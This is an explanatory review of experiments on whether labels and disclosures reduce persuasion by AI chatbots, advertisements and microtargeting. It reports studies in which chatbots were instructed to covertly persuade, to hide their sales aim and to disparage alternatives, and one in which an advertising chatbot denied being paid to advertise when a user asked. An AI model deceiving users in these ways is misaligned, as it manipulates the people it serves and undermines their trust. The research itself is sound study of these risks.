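Psychologists call this kind of notice a forewarning. In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined earlier experiments in which researchers warned people that someone was about to try to influence them. People who got a warning and then heard the message were generally less persuaded than people who got no warning. The British result matches both this finding and the usual explanation for it, that a warning prompts people to think of objections.

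Wood and Quinn also found that, between the warning and the message, people sometimes moved towards the position they expected to hear, perhaps to avoid looking gullible when the argument came. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked for opinions only before the card and after the chat, so they could not have detected such a shift. Wood and Quinn's finding is a reason to be careful with a warning that appears well before the conversation, or on its own.

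A recent experiment with ChatGPT shows that warnings can also make accurate corrections less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to talk them out of it while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

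Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The milder partisan warning reduced the change by 23%, and a general note about bias in AI had a significantly weaker effect than either. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the strongest one. As in Britain, people who saw a warning stayed engaged. They wrote more and argued more.

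This warning was about bias, which is not quite the same as disclosing intent. If the economists are right, so was the chatbot, and the warning made people less likely to correct a mistake. The researchers also gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings about the same chatbot, and found no significant difference in how well the warnings worked. A rival company or politician could use the same technique to discredit an honest system. An official disclosure that quotes the system's real instructions is harder to abuse, though it could still make people dismiss sound evidence.

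Disclosure weakens some kinds of influence much less than it weakens argument. One example is a default, the option that applies if a person does nothing, such as a box that a company has already ticked. In 2015, Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal asked people to complete a form about the medical care they would want at the end of life, with one option already selected. The default influenced their choices even when the researchers told them about it. Bruns and colleagues reported in 2018 that a default contribution to climate protection also remained effective when it was disclosed.

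The difference makes sense, because someone who knows an argument is a sales tactic can look for its weak points, while someone who knows about a default still has to make the effort to change it and may have no strong preference anyway. This suggests that disclosing intent would protect people more from a chatbot that talks them into buying insurance than from one that has already put the insurance in their basket, though nobody has tested this directly. In the second case, a rule about what the chatbot may preselect would probably work better.

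### One conversation and eight weeks

Researchers paid people to have the conversation in all of these chatbot experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant for 3,160 people to use in daily life. After a month, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

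Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign changed it by 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The hidden campaign's main problem was a lack of opportunities to persuade. Only 60% of the users in that group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added an economics story to the home page and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even if the whole effect came from those users, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

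The study did not test labels, but its results bear on where they would be useful. A notice would tell people the most when an assistant they use every day has a secret instruction to persuade them, but such an instruction had very little effect. Open persuasion was about ten times as powerful, and labeling the source as AI has done almost nothing to weaken it. Disclosing the AI's aim could therefore help most at the start of a conversation meant to persuade. Velez and colleagues think that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make people listen to its whole argument.

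That reassurance applies less to shopping. The assistant in this study could make its point about an economic policy only when the conversation gave it an opening, and at most once in a relevant session. People use a shopping assistant to ask what to buy, so every conversation gives it an opening. The study also covered only one policy, and the researchers chose one on which they expected people to be fairly easy to persuade.

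### What an AI-source label costs

A label can change how much people trust what they read without changing how much it persuades them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, so its results are more representative than those of most online experiments. In mid-2024, participants read a news-style article about basic income. For half of them, it ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

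The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy did not change. The label may have had little effect partly because people saw it only after they had finished reading.

The loss of trust was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. More than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about it, and Wang and colleagues think this unfamiliarity explains part of the loss. If so, the loss should shrink as people get used to AI, although the participants in Ballot's more recent study had all used chatbots and still saw the AI as less neutral.

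Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* found that an AI label made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. This makes a small general loss of trust harder to defend than if it fell mainly on false information. In 2024 they asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were accurate and half repeated health and food rumours. A red label saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

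Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which lends authority to a false claim, and also as cold, which counts against a careful explanation. A simpler possibility is that the label just made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people found believable and false posts that people found doubtful, so this uncertainty would move ratings of both towards the middle. The label made false posts more believable and true posts less so, which is the opposite of what its supporters want, but this is one experiment with eight posts, and it needs repeating elsewhere before anyone bases policy on it.

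Labels have a larger effect when the origin of content bears on whether it is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. People treat a photograph of an event as evidence because they assume a camera was there.

Even a label that works can mislead people about unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They seem to have used the label to judge whether a claim was true, although a label identifying an image as AI-made can't show that.

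AI labels can make public health agencies' messages less credible. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real social media messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on subjects such as melanoma and hearing loss. Some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the messages, though as far as the researchers knew it had not. The notice lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and messages labeled "edited by AI" were rated no more credible than those labeled "generated by AI".

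People who saw the notice also learned less. Their odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower, which Long and colleagues overstate as knowing 17% less of the content. Participants averaged 6.3 correct answers out of 8, so the loss is roughly a quarter of one question. This is small for one person, but an agency that wants millions of people to recognise melanoma would still want to avoid it.

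Another group saw the messages without a notice and then read that journalists had discovered the agency's undisclosed use of AI. They rated the agency half a point less trustworthy than people who had known from the start. How much harm an honest label does may also depend on the audience. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* reports that naming the source did not significantly change how effective young people found anti-vaping advertisements.

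### Disclaimers on political advertisements

Nearly half of American states now ban some deceptive AI content in election campaigns or require a disclaimer on it. Researchers at New York University tested such disclaimers before the 2024 election. Scott Brennen, who led the work, said that "AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI" (Marketplace, *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024).

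A more recent study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested the effect of the disclaimer separately from the effect of the AI. The foundation made two versions of an advertisement for an imaginary candidate for mayor, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval fell sharply as soon as the line appeared, even when the advertisement contained no AI. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust more, and many viewers missed those in smaller type.

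Political consultants have an interest in finding that disclaimers do harm, and Campaigns & Elections gives no sample size, so the result needs independent confirmation. It is still plausible because of the disclaimer's wording. "Manipulated" is an accusation, and viewers can't tell from "manipulated or generated" whether the candidate faked a speech or cleaned up the sound. The disclaimer works partly as a warning label but tells people less than a good AI-source label would.

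AI labels seem to hurt commercial advertisements less than political ones. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that MediaScience, a research company, tested four ways of labelling video advertisements. All four made viewers more aware that AI had produced the advertisements, and none reduced any measure of performance. Viewers may expect artifice in product advertisements and mind it more from political candidates.

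If a disclaimer loses a campaign votes, campaigns in states that require one have a reason to use less AI, much as Chilean yogurt makers had a reason to use less sugar. But Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, analysed the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025 and found that candidates in states with AI disclosure or prohibition laws did not produce measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere.

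A comparison between states cannot show what those candidates would have done without the laws. But the laws mostly cover content that is "materially deceptive", so they probably gave campaigns little reason to stop using AI. A campaign can have AI write every fundraising email without having to add a disclaimer.

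## Sponsorship labels, from articles and posts to chatbots

An AI-source label on a shopping assistant doesn't show whether anyone pays for its recommendations. Newspapers, bloggers and search engines have had the same problem for years, and they mark paid content with sponsorship labels, usually a word or two such as "sponsored" or "advertisement". Researchers have tested these labels on articles and social media posts in dozens of experiments, but have only recently begun to test them on chatbots.

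### Labels that most readers miss

Native advertising is paid content that looks like the news stories or posts around it, so the label is often the only sign that somebody paid. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a web page with a real news story and a labelled native advertisement. Only 17 (7%) identified the advertisement, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise an advertisement labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than one labelled "brand voice" or "presented by".

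In a second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked people's eye movements, and 17% recognised the advertisement as one. Only 40% of viewers looked at a label at the top of the page, where the Federal Trade Commission recommended putting it, while 90% looked at one in the middle. People presumably skip the top to get to the story and are reading by the time they reach the middle.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017), in *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, repeated the test with 800 American adults chosen to resemble the national population. Most read an article about online banking, sponsored by Bank of America and laid out as a page from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Only 9% recognised it as advertising. The odds of recognition were 3.7 times as high with "paid advertisement from" the sponsor as with "partner content", and a larger,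 bolder label roughly doubled them. But recognition was so rare that most readers probably did not recognise the article as advertising even with the most effective label.

These figures may understate how many readers recognized the advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski asked whether there was any advertising on the page, and then where, so a reader who thought "advertising" meant banners could have noticed the label and still answered no. In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn used a more generous measure, testing whether people could tell paid from unpaid content in 29 examples. Even so, on average only 37% of respondents recognized the native advertisements as paid content, compared with 81% for ordinary advertisements.

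Publishers have little reason to make sponsorship labels more noticeable. Readers who recognised the Bank of America article as advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while those who didn't rated it at 4.5. Recognition may not have caused the whole gap, because sceptical readers are probably better at spotting advertisements. But publishers seem to believe that recognition hurts them or their clients. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that sponsored material was too easy to recognise.

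### What changes when people notice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) is the largest summary of this research. It combines 57 data sets, each comparing people who saw a disclosure with people who didn't. The material studied included sponsored blogs, product placement in films and advertising disguised as games.

The results are correlations, converted here to standard deviations by assuming that the groups with and without a disclosure were the same size. Disclosure raised people's recognition that they were looking at advertising by about half a standard deviation, and their understanding that someone wanted to persuade them by about the same amount. Attitudes to the brand fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the credibility of the message or its source fell by about a quarter.

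Intentions to buy or otherwise favour the brand barely changed. The estimated fall was less than a twentieth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant, even with 19 data sets and more than 137,000 people. The meta-analysis covers intentions, not purchases. Since intentions usually change more easily than behaviour, it gives little reason to expect that a sponsorship label on an article or post will reduce sales.

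Eisend and colleagues also found that people who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better but did not like the brand less, while people who understood that the content was meant to persuade them did like it less. These findings are based on correlations between people's answers, so they can't establish cause, but they fit another result from the same analysis. Disclosures that mentioned the intent to persuade raised people's understanding of that intent about twice as much, measured by correlations, as disclosures that left it out. Only six of the estimates came from disclosures that mentioned it, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

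*Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, an earlier review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, found that few people notice disclosures, but that those who do become more aware of the persuasion. Labels may be least useful to children and adolescents, who need them most. In the meta-analysis, disclosure hardly improved their recognition of advertising, but substantially improved adults' recognition.

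The effect of a disclosure also depends on the kind of payment. *Effects of different sponsorship disclosure message types* (2020) reports that people found a product review just as acceptable when the reviewer disclosed a free sample as when they disclosed nothing. Disclosing a payment or a sales commission lowered trust in the reviewer, and disclosing a commission also hurt attitudes to the brand. This makes sense, because a reviewer who is given a blender can still dislike it, while one on commission earns money only if somebody buys it. Readers can't tell from the word "sponsored" alone which of these arrangements applies.

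*Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) reports another experiment, in which people distrusted brand-related content more when a separate message had prepared them to look for persuasion before they saw the sponsorship label. The label alone may not have been enough to alert them.

Advertisers have good reason to pay for recommendations that do not look like advertisements. According to *A meta analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* (2025), which covers 71 papers, influencers raise purchase intentions more than a brand's own posts do. A chatbot that someone consults every day about recipes and job applications may be closer to an influencer than to a banner ad, though this is only an analogy.

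### Choosing a book with a chatbot that sells

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a sponsorship label protects people from a chatbot that is trying to sell them something. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Their software randomly picked a fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore on average as good a match as the others, and a reader who ignored all promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

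One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that suggested five books at a time, one of them sponsored. It ran on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. Some chatbots listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Others had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book, and some of those also had to hide the persuasion. One group with a persuading chatbot got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside the sponsored books throughout.

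| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search page, sponsored books first** | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points down (not significant) |
| **Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first** | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points down |
| **Persuading chatbot, no label** | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 points down |
| **Persuading chatbot, warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points down |
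| **Persuading chatbot told to hide its aim** | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 points down |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

If each group had 1,000 shoppers, 224 would choose a sponsored book on the search page and 612 would with the persuading chatbot, a difference of 388. Adding the warning and labels to the chatbot would lower that number to 555, removing 57 of the 388 extra choices, or about 15%.

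That reduction was not statistically significant, but the researchers planned their sample size to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a drop of 6. Their standard errors imply a margin of error from about 125 fewer sponsored choices per 1,000 to about 11 more. The label might have done nothing or removed almost a third of the chatbot's extra influence. This comparison is also a little less secure than the others because the labelled group was recruited separately and took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

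### What the shoppers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Only 22% of people with the unlabelled persuading chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which book it was promoting, so the difficulty was in suspecting the chatbot at all.

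A score of 35% in the labelled group seems surprisingly low, since these people had read a warning and the answer was printed beside each sponsored book. Many of them may have seen the label but not taken it as a sign of bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the word "Sponsored" but didn't use it to judge the chatbot's advice. Shoppers are used to seeing sponsored results next to unsponsored ones, so participants may have assumed that the chatbot's opinion of a book was independent of the label.

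That assumption was wrong. The persuading chatbots wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an alternative, and were far more likely to say that it suited the reader's tastes. They attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence that gave no reason to read them, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The researchers did not vary these tactics, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices. If they did, the label missed much of the persuasion, which was in what the chatbot wrote about the four unlabeled books.

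The label also barely changed the chatbots' tactics, except that some labelled chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A chatbot told to hide its aim had to tone down its pitch, and 407 of every 1,000 shoppers chose a sponsored book. The figure was 555 when shoppers knew from the start that the chatbot was promoting some of the books. An operator interested only in sales would therefore do better to accept the label and sell hard than to tone down the pitch to avoid notice. Regulators may then meet less resistance to a labelling rule, but the result also suggests that the rule may have little effect on shoppers.

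### A book worth less than a dollar

Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking $1 in cash. Only about 35% kept the book, even though titles in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The share didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the persuading chatbots changed which book people picked without making them more eager to own one.

Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots truly convinced people, because people talked into a book they did not want would have taken the money. But the sponsored books were picked at random from good matches, so a reader who gave in to the sales pitch should have been about as happy as anyone else. The equal shares suggest that persuasion did these readers little harm, though they do not show that it convinced them of much, since two-thirds of all participants valued their choice at less than a dollar.

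At the end, the researchers explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored, and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The share hardly changed among search users.

The most informative result is that the labelled group changed as much as the others. These people already knew that the chatbot promoted some books and could see which ones. They must have learned something more from the debriefing, presumably that the chatbot had been instructed to steer them. The debriefing was closer to an intent disclosure than the label was, but it came after the choice and from researchers describing a study of manipulation, which would make people wary.

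### Advertisements inside the reply

A chatbot can also put advertisements in its answers to people who aren't shopping. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built such a chatbot and had 179 people use it for everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, under the pretext of studying its personality. About a third got a version with no advertisements, a third got one that included personalised product mentions in its replies, and the rest got the same advertisements with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. The link opened an explanation of why the user was seeing the advertisement.

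About half of the people in the labelled group did not notice the link, and only a few clicked on it. Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands in the replies, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One said, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored". Others thought the advertising links were references, which made the chatbot seem better informed. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version with no advertisements.

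The label lowered trust in the chatbot, and many participants called the practice manipulative once advertising came up in the survey. Users most liked the version that gave them the least information, so operators face the same temptation as news publishers to disclose less.

Participants who became suspicious tended to question the chatbot. About 18 asked it about the advertising or told it to stop, many more than clicked on the link. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. A label in the corner of the screen is not much use if users naturally ask the chatbot next and it denies that it is advertising. Tang and colleagues recommend building the explanation and the controls into the conversation, which would help only if the chatbot had to answer truthfully.

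The study had about 30 people for each combination of model and condition, so it is better evidence of what kinds of reaction occur than of how common they are. The chatbot also advertised at every remotely relevant opportunity, almost eight times per conversation on average, so advertising might be harder to notice in a commercial system that did it less often. In a later article, two of the researchers write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products, but the experiment recorded what people said about the influence and gave them nothing to buy.

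### A bank's chatbot and two index funds

Unlike the book experiment, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gave people a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much of a regular income to invest, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

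Someone who invests 100 units at a time keeps 98 × 0.91 ≈ 89 in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 ≈ 91 in the second, before any change in the index, so the second fund is better whatever the market does. Someone who invests 45 units does better in the first fund, keeping about 39 units rather than 38. The calculation is simple once you know how to set it up, but only 64% of people with no adviser got it right.

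The others got advice from a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or from a person, and the researchers randomly chose which fund the adviser would promote. Some participants saw the chatbot described neutrally as an "AI advisor". Others learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investor's choice of fund. Human advisers worked for a similar bonus, and the investors knew this too.

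| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral chatbot** | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| **Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed** | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| **Lay person on a bonus, interest disclosed** | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| **Financial adviser on a bonus, interest disclosed** | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The disclosure probably did little to protect investors, though Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make them more sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, people who knew of the bank's interest chose correctly only 0.8 percentage points more often than people who didn't, with a margin of error from 7 points less to about 9 points more. Bad advice from the neutral chatbot had lowered the share of correct choices by 29 points, so the disclosure reversed less than a third of that drop at best, and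 probably almost none of it.

Being able to choose correctly without help also gave people little protection. Among those who had invested enough for the fund with the lower percentage fee to be better, 88% chose correctly with no adviser, but 48% did when the bank's chatbot argued for the other fund. Investors were only slightly less satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, rating it 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.98 when it promoted the better one.

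The disclosure in this experiment told investors that the bank had an interest in their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. A careful reader could guess that the bank would profit from whatever its chatbot recommended, but might also suppose that the bank earned something either way. The disclosure also appeared with the bank's name. If some people trust a bank's adviser more than an anonymous one, that extra trust could have offset some added suspicion, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

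### Why the intent disclosure did more

The intent disclosure on the British campaign chatbot cut the attitude shift by about half. Sponsorship notices had much less effect on people choosing a book or a fund, and small samples can't explain all of the difference. If the warning and labels had halved the persuading chatbot's extra influence, about 42% of shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book. The actual figure was 55.5%, with a margin of error that extends down to about 51%. The fund experiment was also large enough to rule out a halving, though neither experiment was large enough to distinguish a small effect from none.

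One likely reason is that the notices given to the book buyers and investors were less specific than the British one. The British participants saw the chatbot's position, its methods and part of its instructions. The book buyers learned only that the chatbot would promote some products, and the investors only that the bank had some interest in the outcome. Research on ordinary advertising supports this explanation. People like a brand less when they understand the intent behind a message, and they object more to a commission than to a free sample.

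Specificity can't be the full explanation, though. "This chatbot will promote some products" already discloses an intent of sorts, and the "Sponsored" labels showed exactly which products. But the book buyers weren't told how the chatbot would persuade them. A notice that it had instructions to talk them into the sponsored book, and might make the other four sound worse, would have given them something to look for. Nobody has tried such a notice on a shopping assistant.

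The British participants had also rated the policy before the conversation, so a person who distrusted the chatbot could keep her original view. Few of the book buyers could have had a settled view of a novel they had just heard of, and they had to pick something. The investors were even worse off, because a person who learns that her adviser is biased still doesn't know which fund is cheaper. If she can't compare the costs herself, the chatbot's argument may be the only one she has.

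Ignoring the label was also fairly reasonable, because little was at stake. A sponsored book was as likely to suit the reader as any other, and most readers did not value their choice at a dollar. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, going by the fees, the exchange rate and the odds that the researchers set. People choosing a pension might take a disclosure more seriously, but they might also rely more on advice, because a pension is harder to understand than a novel. Neither experiment varied the stakes, so it is difficult to say which effect would be stronger.

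Some of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. A label can halve a shift in opinion on a 100-point scale, but a shopper either chooses the sponsored book or doesn't. A label could make many people slightly less keen on the book without changing their choice, as long as it remains their favourite of the five. After a warning that a chatbot will try to change their opinion, it is also easier for people to report an unchanged opinion than to find a different book.

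A fair comparison would test both kinds of notice on the same chatbot. Researchers could show one group of shoppers a "Sponsored" label, a second group the chatbot's actual instructions, and a third group no notice, then record what each group buys with its own money. Until someone does this, the evidence that the intent disclosure works better comes from comparing experiments that differed in almost everything else.

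### How companies sell chatbot advertising

Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since tried them in their own chatbots, according to *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had once called advertising a "last resort", but by May 2026 the company was rolling out ads in ChatGPT and promising that they would not alter the chatbot's replies. Tang and Shin write that Federal Trade Commission rules require a disclosure such as "ad" or "sponsored", though the words may be faint or hard to see.

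If OpenAI keeps its promise, its advertising will look more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment than the persuading one. Keeping the promise could therefore help users much more than the label. Removing the sales pitch from the replies, while still listing sponsored books first, lowered sponsored choices from 612 per 1,000 to 268. Labelling the sales pitch lowered them to 555. These figures come from one experiment with books, but the gap is so wide that it would probably remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

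A promise that advertising won't change a chatbot's replies is harder to check than a label. Anyone can see whether the word "sponsored" is on the screen, but to check the promise an outsider would have to compare the chatbot's answers with and without an advertiser present, or read its instructions. Tang and Shin think that personalised advertisements inside replies would be a small change from what companies already do, and that many users would not notice it.

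A sponsorship label also doesn't cover steering that no outside sponsor has paid for. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. People who shopped with the help of ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than people who used ordinary search. Those whose chatbot had instructions to steer them towards more expensive items spent the most, over €1 extra on average, but their purchases had no better customer ratings. Zac and Gal did not test a label, but a sponsorship label would probably have had nothing to disclose, because no brand had paid for a recommendation. A retailer that runs its own assistant, as Amazon and Walmart do, can also profit from more expensive purchases without a brand paying for recommendations. Shoppers would need an intent disclosure to learn about this steering.

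Meta instead uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, so an advertisement appears outside the conversation, possibly days later. A "Sponsored" label on it would be accurate, but a user would not learn from it that she is seeing an advertisement for running shoes because she told a chatbot about her knees.

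## Telling people that a message was fitted to their personality or emotions

Companies can fit messages to people in several ways, and a notice about one may reveal nothing about the others. A campaign can match an advertisement to a stored profile of someone's age, values or personality. A chatbot can change its tone during a conversation because the user seems anxious. A companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, can gain influence over months as a user grows attached to it. Several experiments have tested notices about stored profiles, and one small experiment has tested a notice about emotional adaptation. Legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots, for which there is the least evidence.

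### Advertisements matched to personality

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rate a political advertisement as slightly more persuasive when it suits their personality. The researchers asked 440 British people, and then another 804, to rate ten real Facebook advertisements. A language model had scored each text for its appeal to people high in openness to experience, a trait that includes enjoying novelty. The further an advertisement's score was from the reader's own openness score, the less persuasive the reader found it. The researchers estimated that removing a typical mismatch would lead about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 to rate an advertisement above the middle of the persuasiveness scale. Matching helped even less when ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements to suit each kind of reader.

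Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a warning would cancel the persuasive advantage of matching advertisements to personality. They ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people who had scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each person rated fifteen text-only political advertisements. Five did not match the person's personality, five matched it, and five matched it but appeared under a pop-up warning that the person had to close. In the second and third studies, the warning began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

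| Points on a five-point scale | 666 people | 432 people | 669 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantage of matched over unmatched advertisements** | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| **Reduction when a matched advertisement had the pop-up** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The reduction was statistically significant only in the third study, and only barely. Carrella and colleagues also ran equivalence tests and concluded that the pop-up made no practical difference in any of the three. But they counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and that is more than half the advantage of matching in every study. A rough average of the three studies puts the pop-up's effect at 0.04 points and the advantage, which was small to begin with, at 0.18. The pop-up may therefore have removed about a quarter of the advantage, with a margin of error from almost nothing to nearly half.

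These figures are also people's own ratings of the advertisements. Participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Overall, I like this ad", and nobody measured whether they changed their minds about a party or policy. Researchers disagree about how well such ratings predict which messages persuade. The problem is worse here because the pop-up warning said that the advertisement suited the person seeing it, and someone could agree, rate it highly and still not be persuaded. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants took the warning as confirmation of a good fit. They also suggest that a warning might still reduce clicks or sharing, which they did not test.

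The participants also had less to object to than most Facebook users, because the researchers told them that the personality scores came from their own answers to earlier surveys on the same platform. Kim, Barasz and John found that advertisements became less effective when people learned that an advertiser had used information from elsewhere, or had inferred it without asking. Telling people where the data came from might therefore have more effect than telling them that the message was fitted to them. The EU's Regulation 2024/900 partly does this by requiring disclosure of the main targeting parameters for political advertisements, but Carrella's pop-up was not a notice of that kind.

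### Spotting a targeted advertisement

Another way to protect people is to teach them about the trait that advertisers are targeting. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) gave British women aged 18 to 40 a short questionnaire on extraversion and told them how they compared with other people. The women then judged whether each of ten advertisements for beauty products targeted their own personality type. Half the advertisements had slogans for extraverts, such as "Love the spotlight", and half had slogans for introverts.

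They were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had first answered a questionnaire on an unrelated trait. Guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, women who filled in the extraversion questionnaire but got no feedback scored 83%. Women who only read a description of extraversion scored 72%, about the same as women who read about the unrelated trait. This suggests that a label that only names the trait may help little, because people seem to need to think about where they stand on it.

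Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured only whether people could detect targeting, although the result is sometimes taken as evidence that people can learn to resist it. People detect a targeted advertisement by recognizing that it fits them, and resist it by liking the product less or doubting the claim more because of that fit. A woman who loves parties can recognize that a party-themed lipstick advertisement is aimed at her and still buy the lipstick. The participants also knew that the advertisements targeted different personalities and had the job of sorting them, unlike people scrolling through their phones.

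Carrella's pop-up warned people about the matching, so they didn't have to detect it themselves, but the matched advertisements still kept most of their advantage. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two teams studied different traits and products, and the people who saw the pop-up had not just been thinking about their own personalities. Carrella and colleagues propose combining the warning with the questionnaire, which would be a good test of whether self-knowledge helps people resist advertisements they know are matched to them.

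### A chatbot with a profile

A chatbot can use a stored profile to choose its arguments as well as its style. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested the two separately. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The stocks were about equally good investments, and the AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. For an independently chosen half, it adapted its manner to their personality. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

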